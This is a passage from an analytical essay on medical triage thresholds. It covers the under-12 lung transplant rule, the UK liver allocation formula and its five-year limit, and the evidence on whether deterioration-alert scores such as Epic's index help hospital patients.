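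The Task Force calls its guidelines a "living document" and wanted hospitals to collect data during a pandemic so that it could revise them. But in spring 2020 the 2015 protocol was still in place, with a score designed for sepsis. Enforcement is even weaker, because the guidelines are voluntary. The Task Force chose this deliberately because it thought regulations or legislation would be too static for a protocol that nobody had yet used in a crisis. Germany instead put its triage criteria in a statute. Enforcement and revision conflict, since making a rule easier to change also makes it less binding.

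A fair process also can't guarantee a good threshold. Even if New York had met all four conditions, SOFA would have predicted deaths from COVID-19 just as badly. The process could have let someone with Raschke's results force a change, but the change would have to come before the ventilators ran out to do much good.

Ashana wrote in 2021 that no hospital had yet needed to use its crisis standards, so most of the evidence on ventilators comes from simulations. Donor lungs are always scarce, and a fixed line for allocating them was challenged in court in 2013.

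### The under-12 lung rule

Sarah Murnaghan was ten and had cystic fibrosis. She had waited 18 months on the children's list for a lung transplant, and her doctors expected her to die within weeks without one. *The End of "Under 12"* (Pediatrics Nationwide, 2014) explains that the "under-12 rule" put children on a separate waiting list because of their age, whatever their medical need. Adolescents and adults came before Sarah for lungs from older donors, even if they were less ill.

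The rationale for the rule was that very few young children receive lung transplants, which makes it hard to estimate how much they would benefit compared with adults. According to Good Morning America's *Girl Prompts Organ Transplant Policy Review*, only 20 children under 12 were waiting for lungs nationwide in May 2013. But a lack of data about ten-year-olds doesn't show that they benefit less, and children's lungs don't change abruptly when they turn 12.

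Her parents sued, and on June 5, 2013, Judge Michael Baylson issued a temporary restraining order. According to a notice from UNOS (2013), which runs the national transplant network, the order required the network to consider Sarah alongside older candidates for lungs from adolescent and adult donors, regardless of her age. The network complied by giving her a second record in its database with a false date of birth, so that the system would treat her as a 12-year-old. Staff had to change the input because the software evidently had no way to enter an exception to the rule.

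Baylson's reasoning, as Courthouse News quotes it, depended on timing. The network had called an emergency meeting for June 10 to consider suspending the rule, which suggested legitimate doubts about it. If the network did suspend the rule, he wrote, it would be a tragedy for Sarah to have died before the meeting. This is a good argument for a temporary exception when a rule is under review and the harm is irreversible, but it would not justify ignoring the rule whenever a patient is close to death, since most people near the top of a transplant list are.

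At the meeting, the network's executive committee kept the rule but allowed transplant programmes to request that a child under 12 be classed as an adolescent while keeping their place on the children's list. Good Morning America's *Girl Prompts Small Change Organ Transplant Policy* reports that a national lung review board would decide each case. Sarah received a transplant on June 12.

The case weakens the argument that a public rule is one the public has debated. Anyone could have read the under-12 rule, but ABC's reporters called it "little-known", and it was reconsidered only after a dying child's case drew national news coverage. The case also shows how exceptions can be unfair. Sarah's parents had lawyers and press attention, which most of the other children on the list did not, and any lungs she received would be lost to another patient who wasn't represented in court. Having a specialist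 board decide exceptions addresses the unequal access to lawyers and press, because any child's transplant programme can apply and the board can hold them all to the same standard. The board can also weigh the claims of other candidates, which is hard for a judge who hears from only one family.

NBC News' *Lung Transplant Rule That Saved Sarah is Final* reported that at least 11 other children sought an exception over the following year. Of the 12 children including Sarah, seven received transplants, three died waiting and two came off the list, one because the child was too ill. Five of the seven received lungs from donors aged 11 or younger, which they could have received without an exception. One received an adolescent's lungs, and Sarah received two sets from adults because the first set failed. Only two of the 12 children therefore received lungs that the exception made available to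 them. In 2014 the network's governing board permanently abolished the under-12 rule.

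## The five-year limit in the UK's liver allocation algorithm

The UK's formula for ranking patients who need a liver counts survival only over the next five years. This limit applies to patients of every age, but it puts younger adults at a disadvantage. Its effect is harder to see than that of the under-12 rule, which was an age limit in a published policy, so anyone who read it could tell whom it held back.

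NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced the formula in March 2018 as part of its National Liver Offering Scheme. Under the earlier system, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*.

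The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the health service considered three goals for the new scheme. One was to give livers to the sickest patients, who may not live long after a transplant. Another was to give them to the patients who would live longest after a transplant, who may be well enough to wait. The health service chose the third, which was to give each liver to the patient who would gain the most extra days of life from it. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group had recommended this in 2014, after looking for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list.

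### How a liver reaches a named patient

The scheme mainly covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury. If the donor died because their heart stopped, the liver goes to the local transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient as before.

Some patients are offered livers before the formula is applied. Super-urgent patients, such as those whose liver has suddenly failed, are offered any liver first. A few other groups come next, including children with a liver cancer called hepatoblastoma and people who need more than one organ. If the liver is suitable for splitting, centres with child patients can also claim part of it.

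Otherwise, the computer randomly picks one of two lists. It has a 90% chance of picking the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, and a 10% chance of picking the list for "variant syndromes", such as intractable itching, which can make life unbearable without putting the patient at high risk of an early death. The computer ranks patients on the variant list by waiting time. On the main list, it first removes patients who weigh over 20 kg more or less than the donor, then ranks the rest by Transplant Benefit Score.

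The transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond to an offer. Its surgeon may decline the liver but may not give it to a different patient, so the ranking is a hard stop. The policy describes taking a liver out of order only among super-urgent patients, and the surgeon must first discuss this with the surgeons of higher-ranked patients.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 2,389 livers went to patients on the main list through named offers, which are based on the score, between March 2018 and September 2025. That is about 36% of the 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors in the period.

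### Subtracting one prediction from another

The score uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of liver disease, kidney function, several blood tests and, for those with cancer, the size and number of tumours. It also uses six facts about the donor, including age, cause of death and diabetes, so a patient's score changes with every liver.

From these facts, one statistical model estimates how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and another estimates how long they would survive with this particular liver. Neither predicts a date of death. Each gives the chance that the patient will still be alive on any future day, and the score adds up the differences over five years, or about 1,826 days:

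score = sum over 1,826 days of (chance of being alive with the transplant − chance of being alive without it).

If a patient has a 90% chance of being alive on a given day with the transplant and a 40% chance without it, that day adds 0.5 to the score. Days after the fifth year don't count, so the highest possible score is about 1,826, for a patient certain to die today without the liver and certain to live five years with it.

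The computer calculates scores in days to five decimal places and breaks any tie by registration number. Two scores can differ by less than one second of predicted life, so ties will be extremely rare, although the predictions are nowhere near that accurate. New York's ventilator protocol, by contrast, drew lots among patients with similar scores.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, attributes the five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. The groups object that the limit underestimates the benefit to younger people.

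### A younger and an older patient

An invented example shows how the limit can reverse a ranking. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose doctors know exactly how long two patients will live.

| | Patient aged 32 | Patient aged 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Survival with this liver | 30 years | 12 years |
| Full gain from the transplant | 27.5 years | 11 years |
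| Gain within five years | 2.5 years | 4 years |

The younger patient would gain 16.5 more years than the older one but ranks lower. Both would live more than five years after a transplant, but the formula counts only the first five years for each. Their ranking therefore depends entirely on who would die sooner without one.

Raising the limit to ten years wouldn't change the order, because the older patient would still lead by 9 years to 7.5. The younger patient would come first only if the limit were above 13.5 years. Statisticians could estimate survival over that long only by using transplants from more than a decade ago, when surgery and drugs were different, or by extrapolating from shorter records. A very long limit would also favour young patients even when they could safely wait and an older patient could not. Every limit favours some ages over others, so choosing one also means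 deciding how much priority to give the young.

Something similar happens with data from real patients. Researchers calculated scores for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease, using ages and blood tests recorded at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh and synthetic data for the other inputs. They compared patients aged 25–49 with those aged 60 or over. UKELD, in the first row, is a British measure of liver disease severity based on four blood tests.

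| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill as measured by UKELD, but the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. Predicted survival after a transplant hardly differed, since both groups were close to the maximum of 1,826 days. Almost all of the gap came from predicted survival without a transplant. Between age groups, a score meant to balance need against benefit therefore ranks patients much as a score based on need would.

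The limit is therefore only half of the explanation. It excludes the extra years that younger patients would live after a transplant, but the model of survival without a transplant also gives older patients a large advantage. Some of the difference in survival behind that advantage is probably real, because a 65-year-old with a failing liver is likely to be less able to survive it than a 35-year-old with the same blood results. It is hard to check whether the real difference is as large as threefold. Patients leave the waiting list when they get a transplant or become too ill for one, so the records seldom show how long someone would have lived without a transplant.

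In this model, an older patient could score high enough to expect an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list with chronic liver disease. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The researchers also examined the American and Eurotransplant systems, which did not prioritise patients by age.

### Deaths on the waiting list

After the scheme began, the share of livers going to older recipients rose. The median age of people joining the list was 55 in the year before the scheme and has stayed between 54 and 56 since, so the new ranking most likely caused the shift.

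The main defence of the scheme is that it did what its designers intended. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the scheme's aims as more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Short-term mortality on the list did fall, and death rates became equal across the age range. If older patients had been dying more often while they waited, giving them more livers corrected that inequality, although it also created another.

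The younger patient in the example may also lose less than the table shows. The formula compares a transplant now with no transplant, but someone who can survive for 2.5 years may well get a liver later. If a suitable one arrives in time, giving the first liver to the 64-year-old saves both patients, and the scheme's defenders can fairly say that the younger patient's 27.5 years are delayed rather than lost.

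That argument fails if the younger patient is repeatedly passed over for new arrivals. Waiting time doesn't raise a patient's score on the main list, because research found that counting it did not help meet any of the three goals. One person told the charities that they had waited over three years for a transplant at 39 and were too ill to work by the second year. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had planned to take their own life if things got worse. The score treats a day of waiting in that condition as equal to a day in good health.

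The official figures give the scheme only moderate support. The table shows the range across yearly groups of adults on the ordinary waiting list:

| Died, or left the list because their condition worsened | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years of joining | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The best years under the scheme were clearly better than those before it, but the worst were no better. But the UK performed 1,017 liver transplants from deceased donors in the year before the scheme and an average of about 883 a year afterwards, while the number of people joining the list stayed about the same. Keeping deaths near their old level with 13% fewer transplants may count as a success. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the ranking, because the pandemic reduced transplants and, for over three months in 2020,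 NHS Blood and Transplant let centres use an offered liver for any clinically urgent patient, not only the one named.

Survival in the first year after a transplant didn't change significantly. This is reassuring about the older recipients, but it can't show whether the scheme increased life-years overall. One-year survival counts a 32-year-old and a 64-year-old who are both alive after a year the same, however long each goes on to live, and the score has the same limitation at five years.

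### Changing the formula

NHS Blood and Transplant records an agreement, made before the launch, to update the score's estimates regularly so that they matched current practice. By late 2019 its monitoring committee had become concerned that liver-cancer patients were getting few named offers, and its advisers set up a group to examine an update. The new estimates took effect in October 2022.

In March 2023 *The Lancet* published a letter by Attia and colleagues, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, which PSC Support and the other charities cite in connection with the problem for cancer patients. In May 2023 the scheme's managers removed the effect of being in hospital from the non-cancer models, although it had been statistically significant. The charities still wanted independent experts to review the calculation, because patients could not tell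 how much weight each fact carried.

In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes unintentionally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, the change affected how many patients appeared on the lists of named offers.

A formal review of the whole scheme followed. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response of September 2025 to a draft of the review's report, describes several of its recommendations:

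- a score based on need, which should also reflect quality of life and clinical factors that UKELD leaves out;
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable;
- a single system for all patients, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses;
- a tool with which patients and doctors can calculate a score;
- an appeals process for a patient's priority, to begin immediately.

A score based on need wouldn't have to predict survival after a transplant, so it could make the five-year limit irrelevant. By itself, it wouldn't help younger patients much, because the limit already makes the present score behave like a ranking by need, which favours older patients. The recommendation on age probably matters more for a 32-year-old. Even if that recommendation were adopted, a score based purely on need wouldn't count the 30 years that this patient might live with a new liver.

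PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors usually diagnose in young adulthood. It welcomed the changes but pointed out that adjustments agreed earlier had not been implemented for more than five years. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-signed the letter in *The Lancet*. The allocation policy of October 2025 still used the Transplant Benefit Score, and there is no public sign that a new formula had replaced it by October 2026.

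In the meantime, doctors can help a patient who ranks low by using a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped, since the centre chooses who gets it. PSC Support calls this a "lifeline" and wants it to continue until the new system has proved fair. But these livers are about twice as likely to fail, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, so patients whom the formula disadvantages may have to accept a riskier organ. Surgeons also turn down many of these livers. NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* reports that they transplanted only 309 of the 727 donated in the year to March 2025.

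### The National Appeals Panel

The score ranks only patients who are already on the waiting list. To join the list under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026), an adult must have a better than 50% chance of surviving five years after a transplant. Someone with chronic liver disease usually also needs a UKELD of at least 49, which corresponds to a risk above 9% of dying from the disease within a year.

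Since 2011 a National Appeals Panel has considered patients who fall outside the criteria. Each of the UK's seven liver transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal, and four votes are enough for approval. The panel normally decides within five working days, or 12 hours for a super-urgent case. One successful appeal was for a patient with cystic fibrosis whose UKELD was below 49 but who had high pressure in the veins around the liver, a dangerous complication that the four blood tests don't measure directly. The patient later received a liver and a lung transplant in one operation.

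The panel received 149 appeals from 2011 to 2020, about 15 a year. It approved 128 (86%) and declined 19, and the centres withdrew two. For adults, it approved 93% of super-urgent appeals and 80% of the others. Most of the appeals it declined were for patients with cancer. The high approval rate may mean that the panel is lenient, but centres also know the criteria and probably don't submit cases they expect to lose.

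Of the 118 adults approved, 95 received a transplant. Of those, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five, compared with about 95% and 83% nationally for adults having a first, non-urgent transplant on standard grounds. The comparison somewhat favours the panel because its transplant patients had a median age of 39, well below the usual age on the list, and younger people tend to survive surgery better. The survival figures also leave out the 23 approved adults who never had a transplant, at least 12 of whom died waiting or left the list because their condition had worsened.

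The panel can override the criteria for joining the list, but not the ranking. An approved patient with chronic liver disease gets a Transplant Benefit Score like anyone else and may wait for years. An appeal would not help the 32-year-old in the example, who is already on the list and whose problem is their place on it. The panel has more influence over priority in super-urgent cases, which made up 44 of the 95 transplants. It doesn't rank those patients either, but admitting them to the super-urgent list puts them ahead of everyone on the ordinary one.

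Good survival among approved patients shows that the panel chose people who could benefit, but not whether the exceptions saved lives overall, because 94 of the 95 livers came from deceased donors and could have gone to someone else. If the next patient in line got another liver a month later, the exception did little harm, but if that patient died waiting, it may have led to that death. The computer produces an ordered list for many of these livers, so researchers could in principle identify the patients who would have been next and find out what happened to them. This check would be more important if the review's proposal for appeals over priority were adopted, since moving one patient up the list always moves others down.

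## Measuring whether acting at a threshold helps patients

Studies of triage thresholds often lack a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, as do the survival figures for the National Appeals Panel. A hospital can count how many flagged patients deteriorated, but it can't tell from that count how many would have deteriorated without the alert.

An evaluation can test whether the score predicts who will deteriorate, whether acting at the threshold helps patients, or whether another threshold would help more. Even a score that ranks patients very well may help nobody if staff already know who is ill or have no treatment to offer. A mediocre score may help if it brings a skilled team to patients who would otherwise have waited. If alerts at a score of 65 help patients, lowering the threshold to 60 might help more of them, or it might overwhelm the staff who respond.

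### What the AUC leaves out

Most published evidence is about prediction. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage and pooled four on predicting critical illness or deterioration among adults in emergency departments. The combined AUC was 0.874.

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the same measure of ranking as the AUROC in the studies of Epic's sepsis model, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. To draw the curve, a researcher tries every threshold and plots the sensitivity at each one against the share of patients without the outcome who would be flagged.

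The AUC summarizes performance across every threshold, so it doesn't describe performance at any one of them. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers imagined two tests, one highly sensitive and the other highly specific. Both had an AUC of 0.725, but only the sensitive one was worth using when missed cases were much worse than unnecessary treatments.

Ashour and El-Banna warn that a high AUC doesn't establish better performance at the thresholds clinicians use, or better outcomes for patients. Many of the studies they reviewed gave incomplete figures for specific thresholds and calibration. The AUC also varies considerably around the pooled figure, and they would expect it to fall between 0.80 and 0.92 in a new setting.

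They did try to estimate the effect on patients, but by projection rather than by observing outcomes. Under assumed thresholds and rates of illness, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits and cause 45 to 120 more false alarms. With the least favourable figures, the change would be worthwhile only if a missed illness were more than 10 times as bad as a false alarm. With the most favourable figures, it would be worthwhile if a missed illness were more than 1.2 times as bad.

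There is even less evidence from primary care. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four studies of triage tools with real patients, and the tools in all four follow written rules or decision trees. The reported rates of "safe" triage ranged from 81% to 97.6%, but the studies defined safety differently. The tool with the highest rate, from Finland, ranked 17% of patients as less urgent than a nurse did, and its evaluators counted most of those rankings as safe. None of the four studies assessed adverse events, so the absence of reported harm is only weak evidence that the tools are safe.

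In practice, too, a score that predicts better doesn't always help patients more. Edelson and colleagues found that the Epic Deterioration Index predicted deterioration less well than NEWS, and that no threshold gave the Epic index a favourable balance between alerts and cases caught. But Escobar (2020) reports that when another hospital automated NEWS, deaths and intensive care admissions didn't change, and nurses largely ignored the alerts. Two studies of the Epic index are among the best evidence that acting on an alert helps patients.

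### Patients just above and below 65

At Stanford Hospital, the Epic Deterioration Index uses 31 clinical measures to recalculate each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Starting in 2021, four general medical units used it to trigger alerts. When a score reached 65, the patient's nurse and physician received a message telling them to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The alert didn't require any particular treatment.

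*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression discontinuity, a design that estimates an action's effect by comparing patients just above and just below the threshold that triggers it. Comparing all alerted patients with everyone else would have been misleading, because the alerted patients were sicker. A patient whose score peaks at 65.2 is hardly sicker than one whose score peaks at 64.8, and a slightly different pulse reading could have reversed their positions, but only the first patient's team gets an alert.

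Very few patients peak within a fraction of a point of the threshold of 65, so the researchers included everyone whose highest score was within 7 points of it, which was 963 of 9,938 patients. On each side of 65, they fitted a straight line relating the score to the share of patients whose care escalated, giving most weight to the patients closest to 65. At the threshold, the line for alerted patients was 10.4 percentage points lower than the line for the others. The two lines should meet there if the alert had no effect.

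The central estimate is one fewer patient with an escalation for every ten alerted at the threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with one fewer in every 125 or one fewer in every five.

An escalation was a call to the rapid response team (critical care staff who come to the ward), a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest. The researchers also estimated the effects on parts of this outcome and on deaths:

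| Outcome | Change at the threshold, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Any escalation or death in hospital | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

Only the first estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The study was too small to show whether the alert prevented deaths. Fewer escalations don't necessarily mean healthier patients, because a rapid response call is a form of care. If the bedside meeting replaced work the rapid response team would have done, calls would fall even if patients were no better off.

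### The assumptions behind the estimate

A regression discontinuity is misleading if staff can move patients across the threshold. A nurse who wanted a doctor's attention might record a higher respiration rate, and the group just above 65 would then include patients the nurse was already worried about. This would be hard with 31 inputs, and it would leave unusually many patients just above the threshold. Gallo and colleagues tested for such a cluster and found none.

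Patients just above and just below the threshold must also be alike in other ways. The researchers repeated the analysis with age, chronic illness and the timing of the highest score in place of the outcome, and none of the three jumped at 65. They also examined 1,731 patients from periods and wards in which the software calculated scores but sent no alerts. Among these patients, escalations were 2.7 points higher just above the threshold, with a confidence interval from −3.7 to 9.1, so there was no sign of a benefit without the alert.

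The width of the band is more troubling. A standard procedure gave a width of 6.09 points, at which the reduction was 11.9 percentage points. The researchers widened the band to 7 because an outlying value seemed to have influenced the procedure. The estimates favoured the alert at every width they tried, from 1 to 15 points, but the confidence interval included zero when the band was wider than 9. The effect may still be real, since patients further from 65 are less alike and a straight line may fit them poorly. But a result from one hospital that weakens this way needs repeating elsewhere.

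Using each patient's highest score causes a subtler problem, because the alert may change that score. Suppose the alert prompts staff to stabilize a patient at 66 who would otherwise have reached 80. That patient is now grouped with those just above the threshold but is probably sicker than they are. Such cases would make the alert look less effective than it is.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to a threshold of 50

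The estimate applies to patients with scores near 65. No patient whose score peaked at 50 triggered an alert, so the study has no data on alerted patients at that score. Extending the line for alerted patients down to 50 would be guesswork. If patients who peaked at 50 had, say, an 8% risk of escalation, no alert could lower it by 10.4 points. A threshold of 50 would also produce far more alerts, and staff might give each one less attention. The effect may be smaller at high scores too, because staff have probably noticed those patients already.

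The result does suggest which way to move the threshold. According to the formula that derives a threshold from harms, acting on a patient exactly at the right threshold brings no expected gain, because the benefits and harms cancel out. If an alert at 65 still does much more good than the staff time it uses could do elsewhere, the threshold is too high. The hospital could lower it to 60, measure again, and continue until the gain at the threshold no longer justified the work. Gallo and colleagues propose this kind of stepwise adjustment.

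### When the threshold or the model changes

An ordinary regression discontinuity assumes that the model and the threshold stay fixed during the study. Suppose a clinic refers patients to a heart disease prevention programme when their predicted risk is above 10%, then raises the threshold to 18% because the programme is full. A patient at 15% would be referred before the change but not after it. If the clinic also retrains the model on its recent patients, each new patient's score depends partly on what happened to earlier ones, and a score of 15% may no longer indicate the same risk.

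*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) compares patients from different periods by calculating the scores, called counterfactual risks, that each patient would have had under earlier versions of the model and threshold. Two patients are comparable if their whole sets of counterfactual risks are similar, even if they came to the clinic a year apart.

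The researchers model how outcomes vary with these sets of scores, separately for patients who did and did not receive the intervention. They use the model to predict each patient's outcome with and without the intervention, then average the predictions, giving most weight to patients whose risk is closest to the level being studied. The sets grow with every update, but successive versions usually differ little, so a few summary numbers can replace the full sets.

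In one simulation, the threshold began at 10%, changed after every 100 patients to keep the referral rate at 30%, and settled at about 18%. The method estimated that a referral at the final threshold raised attendance at preventive care by 24.0 percentage points, close to the 24.7 that the researchers had built into the simulation. In another simulation, the researchers looked for the risk at which doctors would need to treat three patients for one to benefit, and found that it was 30.5%, about three times the starting threshold.

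Researchers can also learn more from a threshold that changes than from a fixed one. In the referral example, some patients at 15% received the intervention and others didn't, so researchers can learn about patients at 15% as well as those at the current line.

A hospital can use the method only if it can still run every old version of its model, which may be impossible with a vendor's product. The method also assumes that each patient's outcome depends only on their own treatment. This assumption is reasonable for cholesterol drugs but doubtful for ward alerts, where a team that answers one call may reach the next patient late. So far the published tests are simulations, in which the researchers knew the true answer and chose the conditions.

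### Before and after TriageGO

A hospital that starts using a new system for all patients at once has no comparison group without it, so it can only compare outcomes before and after the change. Levin and colleagues made this comparison for TriageGO, which recommends urgency levels to triage nurses, at three emergency departments in one health system. Their data covered 174,648 visits in the 180 days before and 180 days after each department started using TriageGO.

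The share of patients in levels 4 and 5, who can use the fast track, rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The median stay fell 19 minutes, from 311 to 292, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of these minutes to TriageGO after adjusting for other differences. Stays shortened even though the departments handled 9.6% more visits, which would usually lengthen waits.

Much else changed over the same period. The first department started in May 2021 and the last in April 2023, so at both sites the "before" period included the winter and the "after" period the summer. At the first site, that winter also fell in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic. Statistical adjustment can remove the effects of measured differences, but not of unmeasured ones, such as a new discharge policy.

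Shorter stays also don't show that patients were safer. Moving more people to level 4 speeds up a department whether or not they belong there, and the harm would fall on the few patients it under-triaged. The main analysis left out the 2.2% of patients who went home before staff decided what to do with them, even though long waits are a common reason for leaving.

The researchers have ties to TriageGO's owner, which gives them an interest in the software appearing valuable. Their financial results depended heavily on how they counted costs. A department's operating margin rose by $12.6 million after the introduction of TriageGO when they treated most of its costs as fixed, but by $0.9 million when they charged the usual average cost for every extra visit. Both figures include revenue from all the additional visits, some of which might have happened without TriageGO.

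### Kaiser Permanente's alert at 8% risk

Kaiser Permanente introduced its alert gradually at 19 hospitals in northern California between August 2016 and January 2019, so Escobar could compare hospitals that had the alert with hospitals still waiting for it. Every hour, the software estimated each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It raised an alert at 8%, which implies counting a missed case as 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At this threshold, it caught 49% of deteriorations and produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

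Ward staff didn't see the alerts. Specially trained nurses working remotely reviewed the patient's records and called a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and contacted the physician.

The study compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to this response with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert if the system had been running, so patients in both groups had crossed the same threshold. In the first group, 15.8% died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjusting for illness, age and trends over time, Escobar estimated that the risk of death was 16% lower with the response (relative risk 0.84, confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). That amounts to about three deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients.

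Death rates after an alert fell at all 19 hospitals once the system started. A coincidental change at one hospital couldn't explain this, so the evidence is much stronger than that from an ordinary before-and-after comparison. The study also looked for harm to patients who did not trigger an alert, since staff might have given them less attention, and found no increase in deaths among them.

The order in which hospitals started was mostly not random. Kaiser drew lots for the order of the first three and scheduled the rest by geography and staffing. Escobar also found no clear change in measurements, treatments or other steps that might explain the lower mortality, so he could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture as the cause. The study counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors, which may have slightly favoured the alert because every hospital was using it in the study's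 final month.

The study compared acting at 8% with not having the system at all. It gives good reason to think the programme helped, but it can't show whether a threshold of 5% or 12% would have prevented more deaths with the same number of nurses.

### The New Jersey hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health used the Epic Deterioration Index to alert rapid response teams automatically at 11 New Jersey hospitals, starting with a pilot at one and then expanding quickly to the other ten. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, while the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care didn't increase significantly.

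The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for differences in risk and by 18% after it, so part of the raw improvement probably came from treating less severely ill patients. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes this as an 18% reduction in mortality, but when deaths are this common, a fall in the odds overstates the fall in risk. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% fall in the odds would bring the rate to about 19.8%, a reduction of 14%.

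The extra rapid response calls are unlikely to account for the whole fall in deaths. Calls rose by 12.2 per 100 stays and adjusted deaths fell by about 3.3, so about one in every four extra calls would have had to save a life. The paper attributes the fall to a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the patient record and automatic notifications to the teams. The study is therefore better evidence for the whole programme than for the particular score or threshold. The rollout was also quicker than Kaiser's, so there was less time when some hospitals had the system and others didn't. This makes it harder to separate the programme's effect from other changes in the same period.

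The Stanford researchers counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome to prevent, while the New Jersey programme was meant to work partly by prompting more calls. The New Jersey programme may have saved hundreds of lives, but it could look harmful by Stanford's measure.

### Infermedica and the Manchester Triage System

The largest reported benefit comes from one of the weakest studies. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three triage systems at a public hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in 2024, with 6,000 patients in each group. One was Infermedica, a commercial program that asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency level. The others were the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System, a set of flowcharts common in Europe. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with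 Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

Boğa describes the patients as randomized in the abstract but calls the study observational in the discussion. The groups don't look randomly assigned. Staff classed 9.9% of the Infermedica patients and 20.0% of the Manchester patients as "poor risk", using the same criteria for all three groups, mainly vital signs on arrival and symptoms. With 6,000 patients in each group, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about 1.3 percentage points. Either the Manchester patients were sicker to begin with, and more of them would have died under any triage system, or the triage system influenced how staff classified them, and adjusting for risk could distort the comparison.

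Other figures are hard to believe. A confidence interval this narrow would require roughly 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in the two groups. So many deaths would be extraordinary in an emergency department, especially since the study excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment. In the satisfaction survey, no Infermedica patient gave a score below 8 and no Manchester patient gave one above 8. Confounding may explain the difference in mortality, but these results suggest the data also need checking before anyone relies on the study.

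### Randomized trials

Randomly deciding who gets an alert removes most of these doubts, because the groups then differ only by chance. Gallo and colleagues cite a review that found only one trial of early-warning alerts that randomized individual patients. That trial sent alerts to a rapid response team and found shorter stays but no reduction in deaths or intensive care admissions. It was much smaller than the Kaiser study and could have missed a modest effect.

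A later trial randomized whole hospital units. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes its results from 74 units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. Some units used a machine-learning score based on what nurses entered in patients' records. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in those units and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions.

Randomizing units instead of patients avoids the problem that a nurse who gets an alert about one patient may watch the others more closely too. But with only 74 units to randomize, rather than 60,000 patients, sicker patients could still have been concentrated in one group by chance. A 42% difference in all deaths is also surprisingly large, because an alert can prevent only the deaths it predicts, and only if treatment works. The trial is good evidence that such a system can save lives, but the size of the benefit needs confirming.

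A stepped-wedge study falls between these trials and a before-and-after comparison. Units start using the system in turn, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes a plan for such a study of Epic's deterioration model in six general medicine units. Nurses there mostly stay in one unit, but doctors work across many, so a doctor could use habits learned from the alerts in a unit that doesn't have the alerts yet. This would make the system look less effective.

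Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units in New York. The software generated alerts in both groups of patients but sent them for only one, so researchers could identify the patients in the other group who would have set off an alert. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the units might explain a difference in outcomes.

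### Randomizing within a band

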